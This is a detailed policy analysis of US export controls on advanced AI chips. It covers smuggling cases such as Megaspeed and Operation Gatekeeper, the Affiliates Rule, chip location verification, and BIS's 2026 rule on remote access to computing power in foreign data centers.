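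The figures from 2026 are narrower. Senator Mike Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, which implies a total of at least $800 million over an unspecified period. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, building contracts and similar documents and found projects worth over $3 billion that depend on restricted Nvidia chips, as Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* reports. That sum includes construction and power supply, and some of the projects were still only planned, so it can't be converted into a number of smuggled chips.

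### Checking customers before a sale

The seller screens the sale first. Before shipping, it checks the buyer's name against the government's lists of restricted parties, asks what the chips are for and resolves any warning signs. Until the November 2026 rule, AI chips could generally go to Singapore or Malaysia without a license, so no official reviewed those sales in advance.

The chip designer is often several sales away from the final user. Nvidia's chips go into other companies' servers, which distributors sell to cloud companies and data centers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

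Megaspeed should have prompted questions early. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces it to 2023, when a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors created a unit in Singapore. BIS guidance lists a buyer with no history before late 2022 as a warning sign, but it was issued in May 2025, when Megaspeed had already been receiving shipments for about a year. Job titles did not reliably show who ran the company. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* says Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang) was managing director from March to November 2023, yet American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025.

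### The 50 percent ownership rule

Checking names also misses subsidiaries. Under the traditional reading of the Entity List, an unlisted, legally separate company can buy items that its listed parent cannot. BIS tried to end this with its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. The rule extends a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, directly or through other firms. It also restricts companies owned to the same degree by parties on the list of military end users or by some parties under Treasury sanctions.

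The rule adds together the stakes of listed owners. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30 percent and 20 percent of another company, which the rule therefore covers. The rule also follows chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60 percent of firm A, and A owns 50 percent of firm B, the rule covers B, even though the listed company's economic share of B is only 30 percent. When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest generally apply. A seller who knows that a listed party owns part of a buyer, but can't find out how much, must resolve the question, get a license or confirm that an exception applies.

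The rule depends on ownership rather than control, so a listed company could appoint most of a firm's board and own 49 percent of its shares without triggering it, although the seller would still have reason to look more closely. A new company with a nominee owner may also pass, because the test works only when the seller can trace the real owners.

The rule was in force for six weeks. Under the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in South Korea in October 2025, Washington suspended it for a year from November 10 in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals (Mondaq, *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, 2026). On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, to match a two-month extension of the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS left the rule's text unchanged and put off considering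 the public comments on it. Unless BIS acts again, the restrictions return when the suspension ends.

This makes the rule hard to rely on as a security measure. Companies have more than a year during the truce to restructure their ownership, and sellers must prepare for a duty that the next trade negotiation may postpone again.

### Finding out where a chip is

After delivery, most information about a chip's location comes from company records and local customs. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that companies can import AI chips into Malaysia without a permit, but since July 2025 they have needed one to re-export powerful American chips. A smuggler who doesn't declare the shipment won't apply for a permit, so customs officers must find the goods themselves.

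Location verification would let the chip supply some of the evidence. The simplest version measures delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The server checks the signature and the time the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

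distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber and 300,000 in a vacuum. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away by fiber, or 750 at the physical limit. A smuggler cannot make the chip appear closer than it is, because a reply can be delayed but not sped up. Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

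A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could have come over fiber from up to 4,000 kilometers away, so the chip could be in southern China or in Malaysia behind a congested network. An inspector would have to find out which. The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, and each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometers to the maximum possible distance.

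The test locates the chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, so an owner who managed to extract the key could keep it in Singapore and move the chip elsewhere. A chip that is switched off cannot respond, though if thousands of chips at one site failed to respond, that would be a reason to inspect the site. The test also cannot identify the user, so a chip in Malaysia passes even when a Chinese developer is renting it.

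The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of monitoring. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, after another committee concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that this version would direct Commerce to require location verification for advanced chips and study further safeguards, and would require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

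Eastland describes the version cleared for the final defense bill in December 2026 as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Inventory monitoring could mean anything from automatic reports by the chips to an annual count by the owner's staff. If Congress passes the bill, Commerce will have to decide which mechanisms qualify.

An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. That objection became harder to sustain on November 30, 2026, when Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors' locations for US government audits. This shows that tracking works when the customer cooperates, but not that it would work against an owner determined to cheat, which is the harder engineering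 problem.

Nvidia also argued in August 2025 that building back doors or remote shutoff switches into chips would give hackers a way in. Supporters of location checks respond that timing a chip's reply to a server requires neither. The check gives the server no control over the chip and reveals no customer data. But any new function adds some risk, and foreign buyers may distrust it whatever its design. Beijing had already questioned Nvidia about the H20's security in 2025.

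### Inspecting data centers abroad

BIS can send people to check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be, but these end-use checks require the host government's cooperation. It has roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. Its total budget was about $191 million for fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed and its affiliates alone imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Straits Times, or about 20 times BIS's 2026 budget.

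BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed in June 2025. In December, the company said that reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry later said that it had never cleared Megaspeed and that any visits were part of routine monitoring. The BIS review did not clear the company either, since the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Inspections show only which chips are on site at the time, so they cannot rule out later diversion.

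Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks, apparently still packed, but no AI chips, a senior official told The Straits Times (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official, who asked not to be named, also alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had gone to Indonesia and much of it on to China, possibly by private jet.

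Empty racks could also mean that the company never finished equipping the data center. Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed-related hardware left his country, and trade records show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received more than 200 shipments. If the Indonesian official is right, either many of those chips had left Malaysia or large shipments went elsewhere. An independent count of chips at the Malaysian sites would settle part of the question. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory the chips, but the firm's findings will be more credible if officials can check them.

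### Investigating and punishing smugglers

BIS can impose fines or deny export privileges without a criminal trial, while the Justice Department handles criminal cases, often with help from the FBI and customs officers. The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*.

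The best-documented case is Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*, from Real America's Voice, cites court papers showing that more than $50 million in payments came from China. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, or 4 percent of CNAS's median estimate for 2024.

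Two other men face charges of conspiring separately with a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Prosecutors say one of them helped arrange sham inspections to mislead American officials. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that Trump announced the new policy on H200 sales the same day. His announcement weakened the message that these chips were too dangerous for China to have, though it did not excuse earlier smuggling.

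In an earlier case involving ALX Solutions, from August 2025, prosecutors charged two people over 21 shipments in twenty months, and agents found empty trays for about 1,000 chips worth more than $25 million, according to 24 Канал's *ФБР дізналося, хто і як постачає Китаю процесори для штучного інтелекту*. Singapore is prosecuting a separate group over servers that may have gone on to other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* puts the number of servers at 917, bought in 41 transactions. With eight chips in each, a common design, they would hold about 7,300 chips.

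| Case | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Aug 2025 | 21 shipments; empty trays for about 1,000 chips worth over $25 million | Two people charged |
| Shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, Nov 2025 | Not given in the committee's summary | Indictment |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Dec 2025 | At least $160 million | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Conspiracy case, Mar 2026 | Billions of dollars, according to a House committee | Three people charged |
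| Singapore server case, 2024–25 purchases | 917 servers | Five people and six companies charged |

Only the guilty pleas in this table establish that anyone committed a crime. The larger claims, including the "billions", remain allegations until a court rules on them or the defendants admit them.

Commerce also says that its monetary penalties across all export-control cases have increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. A few large settlements can produce such an increase. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS about $95 million in July 2025, and the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million in February 2026. Both cases concerned tools for designing or making chips, so the total is weak evidence of how well BIS catches people who smuggle finished AI processors.

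Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, informants whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Rewards suit an agency with few inspectors, because employees of a distributor or data center can see things that officials in Washington cannot. BIS would also need more investigators to handle the additional tips. The House had not yet passed the bill when the Senate did.

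### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. The Justice Department took the lead after the Singapore inspection that month. These dates come from a joint statement of November 16, 2026, which announced no charges and named no specific violation, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

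The purchases are much better documented than the alleged diversion. Importing the chips into Malaysia was lawful, even though they were restricted for China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $35,000, the $4.6 billion in imports would have bought about 130,000 chips, close to CNAS's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Estimates of total smuggling therefore depend a good deal on where this company's chips are. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said some of the chips were reportedly turning up in data centers in Shanghai. Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken servers with Nvidia chips into China, but said his company had found no proof that Megaspeed had done so.

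Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" to China. He later said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list five months before that statement because the company could not inspect some shipments. Huang told senators that his statement matched what Nvidia's investigations had found at the time. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he said he had known of government investigations since "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he learned of the sales ban. House members who questioned both men in private said that Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

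The matter became a national scandal because of Huang's affair with Alice Huang. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded she was passing information to Beijing, which China denies. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes disagreement among officials over the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy. Smuggling and spying require separate proof, since a company can divert chips without an intelligence service's help.

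Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on November 12 without giving a reason. The resignation followed his admission of infidelity and a report of a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive. The directors voted to reinstate him on November 22. They said that he had been candid and that information from government officials showed his return posed no security risk, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). An independent investigation continues into whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that Nvidia has also set up a board committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

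On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, seventeen months after its agents had visited Megaspeed. These were its first additions to the list since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that Megaspeed was still not on the list. The inspection and the press had already alerted Megaspeed in 2025, so a desire to keep a criminal investigation secret hardly explains the later part of the delay.

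With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS had to name Megaspeed's parent and subsidiaries one by one. It also named Apex, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Apex had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. The Affiliates Rule's 50 percent ownership test would not have covered this connection, because a lender with a claim on a company's assets does not own its shares. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

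McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 approvals, argues that the listing has no effect on AI chips. Because BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, he says, the company could still receive foreign-made chips, such as Nvidia's, unless another control covers them (HeadTopics, *US-Sanktionen*, 2026). The November rule may close much of this gap, because it requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unless the recipient has an American parent. The listing can still make it harder for Megaspeed to get spare parts and other American goods, but it does not recover chips that have already shipped.

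## Controlling data centers abroad and the computing power they rent out

Diversion checks are meant to find chips that have been moved somewhere they are not allowed. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, the hardware stays where the exporter sent it, so a ban on shipping chips to China does not apply. To stop the developer, a government has to regulate either the rental or the supply of chips to companies that rent them out. BIS mainly regulated the supply, through an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

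### Why BIS did not count renting as an export

In a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, BIS took the view that selling computing capacity is not an export. In such a sale, the customer supplies the program and gets back the results of its own calculation. In a 2011 opinion, BIS held that a cloud provider makes no deemed export when its foreign technicians can see a customer's controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also let foreign users run software on American servers as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

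This approach made sense while officials worried mainly about leaks of blueprints and source code. A cloud customer received the result of a calculation but not the machine that ran it. In AI training, however, that result is a model the customer can keep.

BIS closed part of the gap in October 2023, when it extended the license requirement for advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever the company put them. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary now needed a license to buy H100s. The collapse of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about this requirement, but BIS confirmed it in guidance of May 31, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). The same subsidiary could still rent H100s from another company. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) records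 that BIS asked the public in 2023 how it should treat "infrastructure as a service", the industry's name for rented computing power. BIS wrote its answer into a rule three years later.

### What section 744.24 requires

The central provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. It applies to advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers these items needs a license if they know the items are going to a data center that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Covered companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data center can be in any foreign country, and no license exception applies.

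Suppose a data center in Japan has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to one Chinese company and 300 to another. Neither company exceeds the limit alone, but together they have access to about 12.7 million TPP. WilmerHale reads the limit as applying to the combined access of all such companies at a site. A supplier who knows of these rentals then needs a license to send the data center any additional advanced chips, apparently even if the new ones are for Japanese customers. The risk of losing future chip supplies gives an operator a strong reason to limit its Chinese business.

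BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. It would therefore consider on its merits an application to put Nvidia B200s in Osaka for a Chinese company to rent, although it still presumes denial for an application to ship them to the same company in Shanghai. The difference may be deliberate, because an operator can cut off a renter's access, while chips can't be recalled once they have been shipped.

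BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its capacity among several buildings. Linked data centers share resources and workloads as one system, and a digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest.

The control also applies after delivery. Because a change of use counts as a transfer, a data center that starts to serve covered companies above the threshold needs a license, even if no chips move and even if the operator had no part in the original import. American cloud companies get no exemption for their foreign sites. According to National Law Review, suppliers who ship without a license must warn the recipient about the license requirement, so an operator will find it hard to claim later that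 it didn't know.

The rule does not cover chips that never left the United States. As National Law Review points out, section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so a Chinese company can still rent a large cluster in Virginia. American authorities can at least subpoena the operator there. But the company can download its model's weights from Virginia as easily as from Malaysia, and the same rule abolished the export classification for model weights.

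### Checking the customer's customers

An exporter needs evidence of how the data center screens its own customers. If the data center does not provide enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the restricted use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Usually, a seller who has heard nothing bad about a buyer faces no such presumption. The rule also causes difficulty for honest data center operators. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that their existing rental contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need.

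The screening must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS wanted to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. It is less clear when such a link makes a customer a covered company. For example, a start-up with its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company seems to fall outside the license test, even if its controlling shareholder lives in Beijing. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the test more broadly, as including companies that Chinese individuals own or control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also says that BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. Data center operators have to guess which reading BIS will apply to the many Asian technology companies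 that have a founder or large investor from China.

According to Holland & Knight, the requirement also extends to a data center whose customer is not itself covered but trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could hire a contractor in Thailand to rent the chips and run the training. Providing models is a much wider category than training them and, read literally, could include a European software company that rents chips in Finland and sells a Chinese bank access to its chatbot. Such a company would probably stay below the threshold if BIS counted only the capacity that serves the bank, but the data center's operator would still have to find out about the company's contract with the bank.

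BIS also limited an exemption for foreign-made products. These products are usually not subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of their value, in most cases no more than 25 percent. Companies cannot use this exemption when they know that a product containing these chips will be used for the restricted purpose.

### Recommender systems and existing customers

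The license requirement does not apply to computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses videos for a social media feed or products for an online shopper, but the operator or supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat, and Chinese internet companies run very large ones for users outside China.

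To qualify, the system must serve only to rank, filter or suggest content or products. WilmerHale understands this to exclude any system that generates new content. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) goes further and excludes any system that incorporates a generative model. Under the stricter reading, a shopping site would lose the exception if it used a language model to interpret search requests, even if it displayed only existing products.

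The exception is hard to enforce because customers can use the same chips to rank videos and to train a language model. A data center operator can measure how busy the chips are and how much traffic they exchange, but generally cannot read an encrypted program. The operator could learn more by requiring customers to use software it supplies or by inspecting their jobs. BIS's reporting requirement gives investigators a statement to check, but a false report may be hard to detect.

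Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies before publication must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. An operator that applies in January could miss the deadline if BIS responds slowly. Operators that continue without a license face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift. An operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips has not exported anything or changed how the chips are used, so BIS may have to rely on its power to restrict future chip shipments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

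### How much computing the threshold allows

National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks would exceed the limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a license, although its limit applied to purchases and the new rule's applies to access.

TPP can be converted into training work. Dividing by 16 gives the number of 16-bit operations per second, in trillions. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 percent of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. A run of 90 days lasts 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

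12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer just under the threshold could therefore do about a ninth of that computation in 90 days.

Using newer chips changes the number of processors allowed more than it changes this result, because the limit applies to the chips' combined performance. A developer can do more computation within the same TPP by using less precise numbers, since chips perform twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. The next table gives the total for several cases, with the share of GPT-4's estimated training compute in brackets. It assumes that the chips reach 40 percent of their peak at either precision, which is harder at 8 bits.

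| Length of run | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.3 × 10²⁴ (11%) | 4.7 × 10²⁴ (22%) |
| 180 days | 4.7 × 10²⁴ (22%) | 9.3 × 10²⁴ (44%) |
| 365 days | 9.5 × 10²⁴ (45%) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ (90%) |

Training at 4 bits would double the figures in the last column again, though developers have less experience with it. Nvidia's B300 has a higher TPP mainly because it does 4-bit arithmetic faster. A developer who trains at 16 bits gets about a third less computation from the B300s allowed under the threshold than from the H100s allowed under it, and has to train at 4 bits to use the whole allowance.

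The table depends on an assumed utilization, but a real training run leads to a similar result. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed but have slower links between chips. On 757 chips, the most that stay under the limit, the same work would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments before the final run, but a Chinese developer could still train a model of that class in one foreign data center without triggering the new threshold.

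By 2026 such a model is well behind the frontier, and developers have trained others with more than ten times the computing power used for GPT-4. The threshold is low enough to prevent a frontier training run in any single unlicensed data center. But TPP measures a rate, so BIS treats a customer who rents 700 chips for a week the same as one who rents them for two years. A limit on total chip-hours would suit training better, since a developer can compensate for having fewer chips by running them longer.

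The limit does much less to restrict the use of a finished model. V3 activates about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and needs roughly 74 billion operations to produce one. If the chips reach only 10 percent of their peak speed, which allows for the time they spend reading memory, capacity just below the threshold yields about a million tokens a second, enough to run 20,000 AI agents at 50 tokens a second each. A group that has stolen a model's weights, or downloaded an open-weight model, can run a large hacking operation with far less capacity.

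### Dividing the work among providers

A developer who wants more computing power can rent from several providers, because BIS counts the capacity at each data center or linked group, not the total a customer rents. Ten unconnected operators could each supply 757 H100s. Over 90 days, at 16-bit precision, the 7,570 chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the estimate for training GPT-4.

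The developer could not easily use all of that computing power to train one model. Chips in a training run must exchange updates constantly, and an ordinary internet connection between rival companies' buildings is far slower than the cables inside one. Engineers can train a model across distant sites, but more slowly. If the developer joined its ten rentals in this way, the sites might well count as linked data centers, but each operator would see only its own share and would have no "knowledge" of the rest.

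Other work is easy to split into separate jobs that need little communication with each other. This includes testing ideas on small models, producing synthetic training data, letting copies of a model practice tasks by trial and error, and serving users. A rule that blocks one large training run but allows these activities still slows a developer down, though by less than the single-site threshold suggests.

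An older provision limits this splitting. The October 2023 rule requires a license for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country. BIS now interprets that phrase to include a covered company that is a data center's main remote user, meaning it uses more than 50 percent of the center's total computing power. A Chinese tenant with 600 of a provider's 1,000 H100s stays below 12,000,000 TPP but falls under the older rule. To avoid both rules, a developer must stay below that threshold and use no more than half of the computing power at each site. Chinese companies that use the same site share its allowance.

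The limit works best when rentals are concentrated in a few large data centers and worst when they are spread across many small customers' accounts at unrelated ones. A hundred sites could together rent out capacity equal to 75,000 H100s without any of them exceeding the threshold. BIS could require operators to report smaller rentals and then add them up by customer, but someone would have to match shell company names across providers in dozens of countries. Investigators face the same problem with smuggled chips.

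### Five countries, foundries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS added a simpler control for countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. It now requires a license to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries, whatever their use. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

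Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month. Section 744.24 still applies, so an American company can fill a Malaysian data center with B200s without a license under the country rule, but it needs one if it rents too many of them to Chinese customers.

The best argument for the exception is that American authorities can reach a company's headquarters, records and executives if they are in the United States. But the exception also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. A Singaporean operator must wait for BIS approval to buy the same chips that Microsoft receives for a site in the same industrial park. Nationality is also an imperfect sign of risk. Even a careful local operator needs a license for every shipment, while a careless American one only has to file reports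 until it passes the threshold.

Chinese companies can also get computing power from abroad by designing their own chips and having a foreign factory make them. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled AI processors, and the new rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is based in a country that needs a license for AI chips. Holland & Knight notes that designers from outside Taiwan and a list of trusted countries cannot qualify as "authorized". That excludes Israel, a close American ally with a large chip-design industry, so Israeli firms that BIS has not individually approved face immediate disruption.

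The same document formally ended the Diffusion Rule. BIS deleted the worldwide license requirement, the exceptions for small orders and for companies from allied countries, and the program of preapproved data centers. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, along with an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster. Exporters again need licenses mainly for the countries of concern that BIS covered before 2025, which Mondaq counted as 46 in 2023, and for the newly added ones. Poland and India no longer face quotas and can buy advanced chips without a license, unless the buyer or its customers trigger another control.

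The Diffusion Rule capped the total chip imports of middle-tier countries, whereas data center operators there now have to watch who rents their chips. The new approach targets the problem better, because a chip used by an Indian hospital doesn't help Chinese developers. But it depends on facts that are much harder to observe. BIS could have counted imports from shipping records, while it can learn who rents a chip only from the operator or by investigating.

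### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would amend ECRA to cover access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The White House's provisions on foreign data centers in the annual defense bill might supply some of the missing authority sooner.

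If an agency asks Congress for new powers and later claims it already had them, the request weakens that claim. It does not disprove it, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power in order to avoid a lawsuit. Whether the agency already had the authority probably differs for each part of the rule.

BIS's legal authority is strong when someone ships a chip to a data center knowing how the chip will be used. ECRA authorizes controls on exports, and BIS has long made licenses depend on the buyer's purpose. This requirement concerns the hardware a supplier sends to a cloud company, whereas the 2009 opinion concerned the service the cloud company sells.

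BIS's claim is weaker when the chips are already in place and the operator only signs a contract with a Chinese customer. BIS relies on its definition of a transfer, which includes a change of use, but the chips perform calculations for paying customers both before and after the contract. To uphold the claim, a court would have to accept that a new customer amounts to a new use of the chips. The hardest case for BIS is a data center that already had Chinese customers before the rule, because even the customer hasn't changed.

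BIS also contends that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered a purchase on behalf of a Chinese company, and any data center where such a company was the main remote user. It advised companies that had violated this requirement to disclose the violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centers "contestable", and there is good reason for doubt. BIS had told the cloud industry since 2009 that providing capacity was not an export, asked in 2023 how it should regulate such services, and then backed a bill to fill the gap. BIS can reply that its claim covers only purchasers and majority users, and that it never promised to exempt them.

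A company that rented most of a data center to a Chinese customer in 2024 must now decide whether to disclose the deal to BIS. Disclosure can reduce a penalty, but it may also concede that BIS interpreted the law correctly. If the company stays silent, it remains exposed to fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. A court might also consider whether companies had fair notice of BIS's interpretation.

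Courts may take time to reach these questions because ECRA exempts BIS's work from the usual rules on judicial review. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS acted wholly outside its powers, or wait and raise the argument as a defense against a penalty. If a court does hear the case, it will not defer to BIS's interpretation of the statute, because the Supreme Court ended that practice for federal agencies in 2024.

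### Who wanted the rule

BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the preamble says the same. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote the text of their rules, although they often write rules after pressure from the White House.

The wording shows that BIS, or someone above it, wanted the public to know who was responsible. If BIS opposed the rule, as WilmerHale's reading implies, its reasons are unclear from the wording. Officials there may have doubted their legal authority, worried about losing chip sales, or thought they lacked the staff to enforce the rule. BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of H200s for China earlier in the year, so it had at least one reason to see the policy as inconsistent.

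Any disagreement matters because BIS must now apply a rule it did not write. It will decide license applications case by case, interpret undefined terms and choose which data centers to investigate. Depending on how willing it is to enforce the rule, BIS could approve most applications or end nearly all large rentals to Chinese companies under the same text, so its first license decisions will show more about the policy than the press release does.

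### Reactions and the comment period

The law firms that advise chipmakers and cloud companies have mostly warned about cost and uncertainty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the rule the most significant expansion of advanced-computing controls under the current administration. WilmerHale finds the threshold "notably low", and Holland & Knight expects a heavy burden on companies throughout the supply chain. These firms have clients who would like a weaker rule and others who will pay for help complying with this one. Their complaint about vague terms is still fair, because they disagree about what some of the provisions mean.

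Eleven days after the rule took effect, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use location software. The software would help an exporter show that the chips had not moved, but section 744.24 also requires the exporter to ask who is renting them.

The week before the rule appeared, the trade minister of Malaysia, one of the affected countries, announced that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These figures would help to find missing hardware but are less useful for monitoring rentals. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 750 of them use roughly a megawatt, which is easy to overlook in a site that draws 100 megawatts.

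To get these governments to cooperate, BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. A government that polices its data centers strictly could lose Chinese customers to a more lenient neighbor, and the threats are meant to outweigh that loss. Trump has also spoken of restricting the data centers that American companies operate abroad, which would undercut the preference that the rule gives those companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil.

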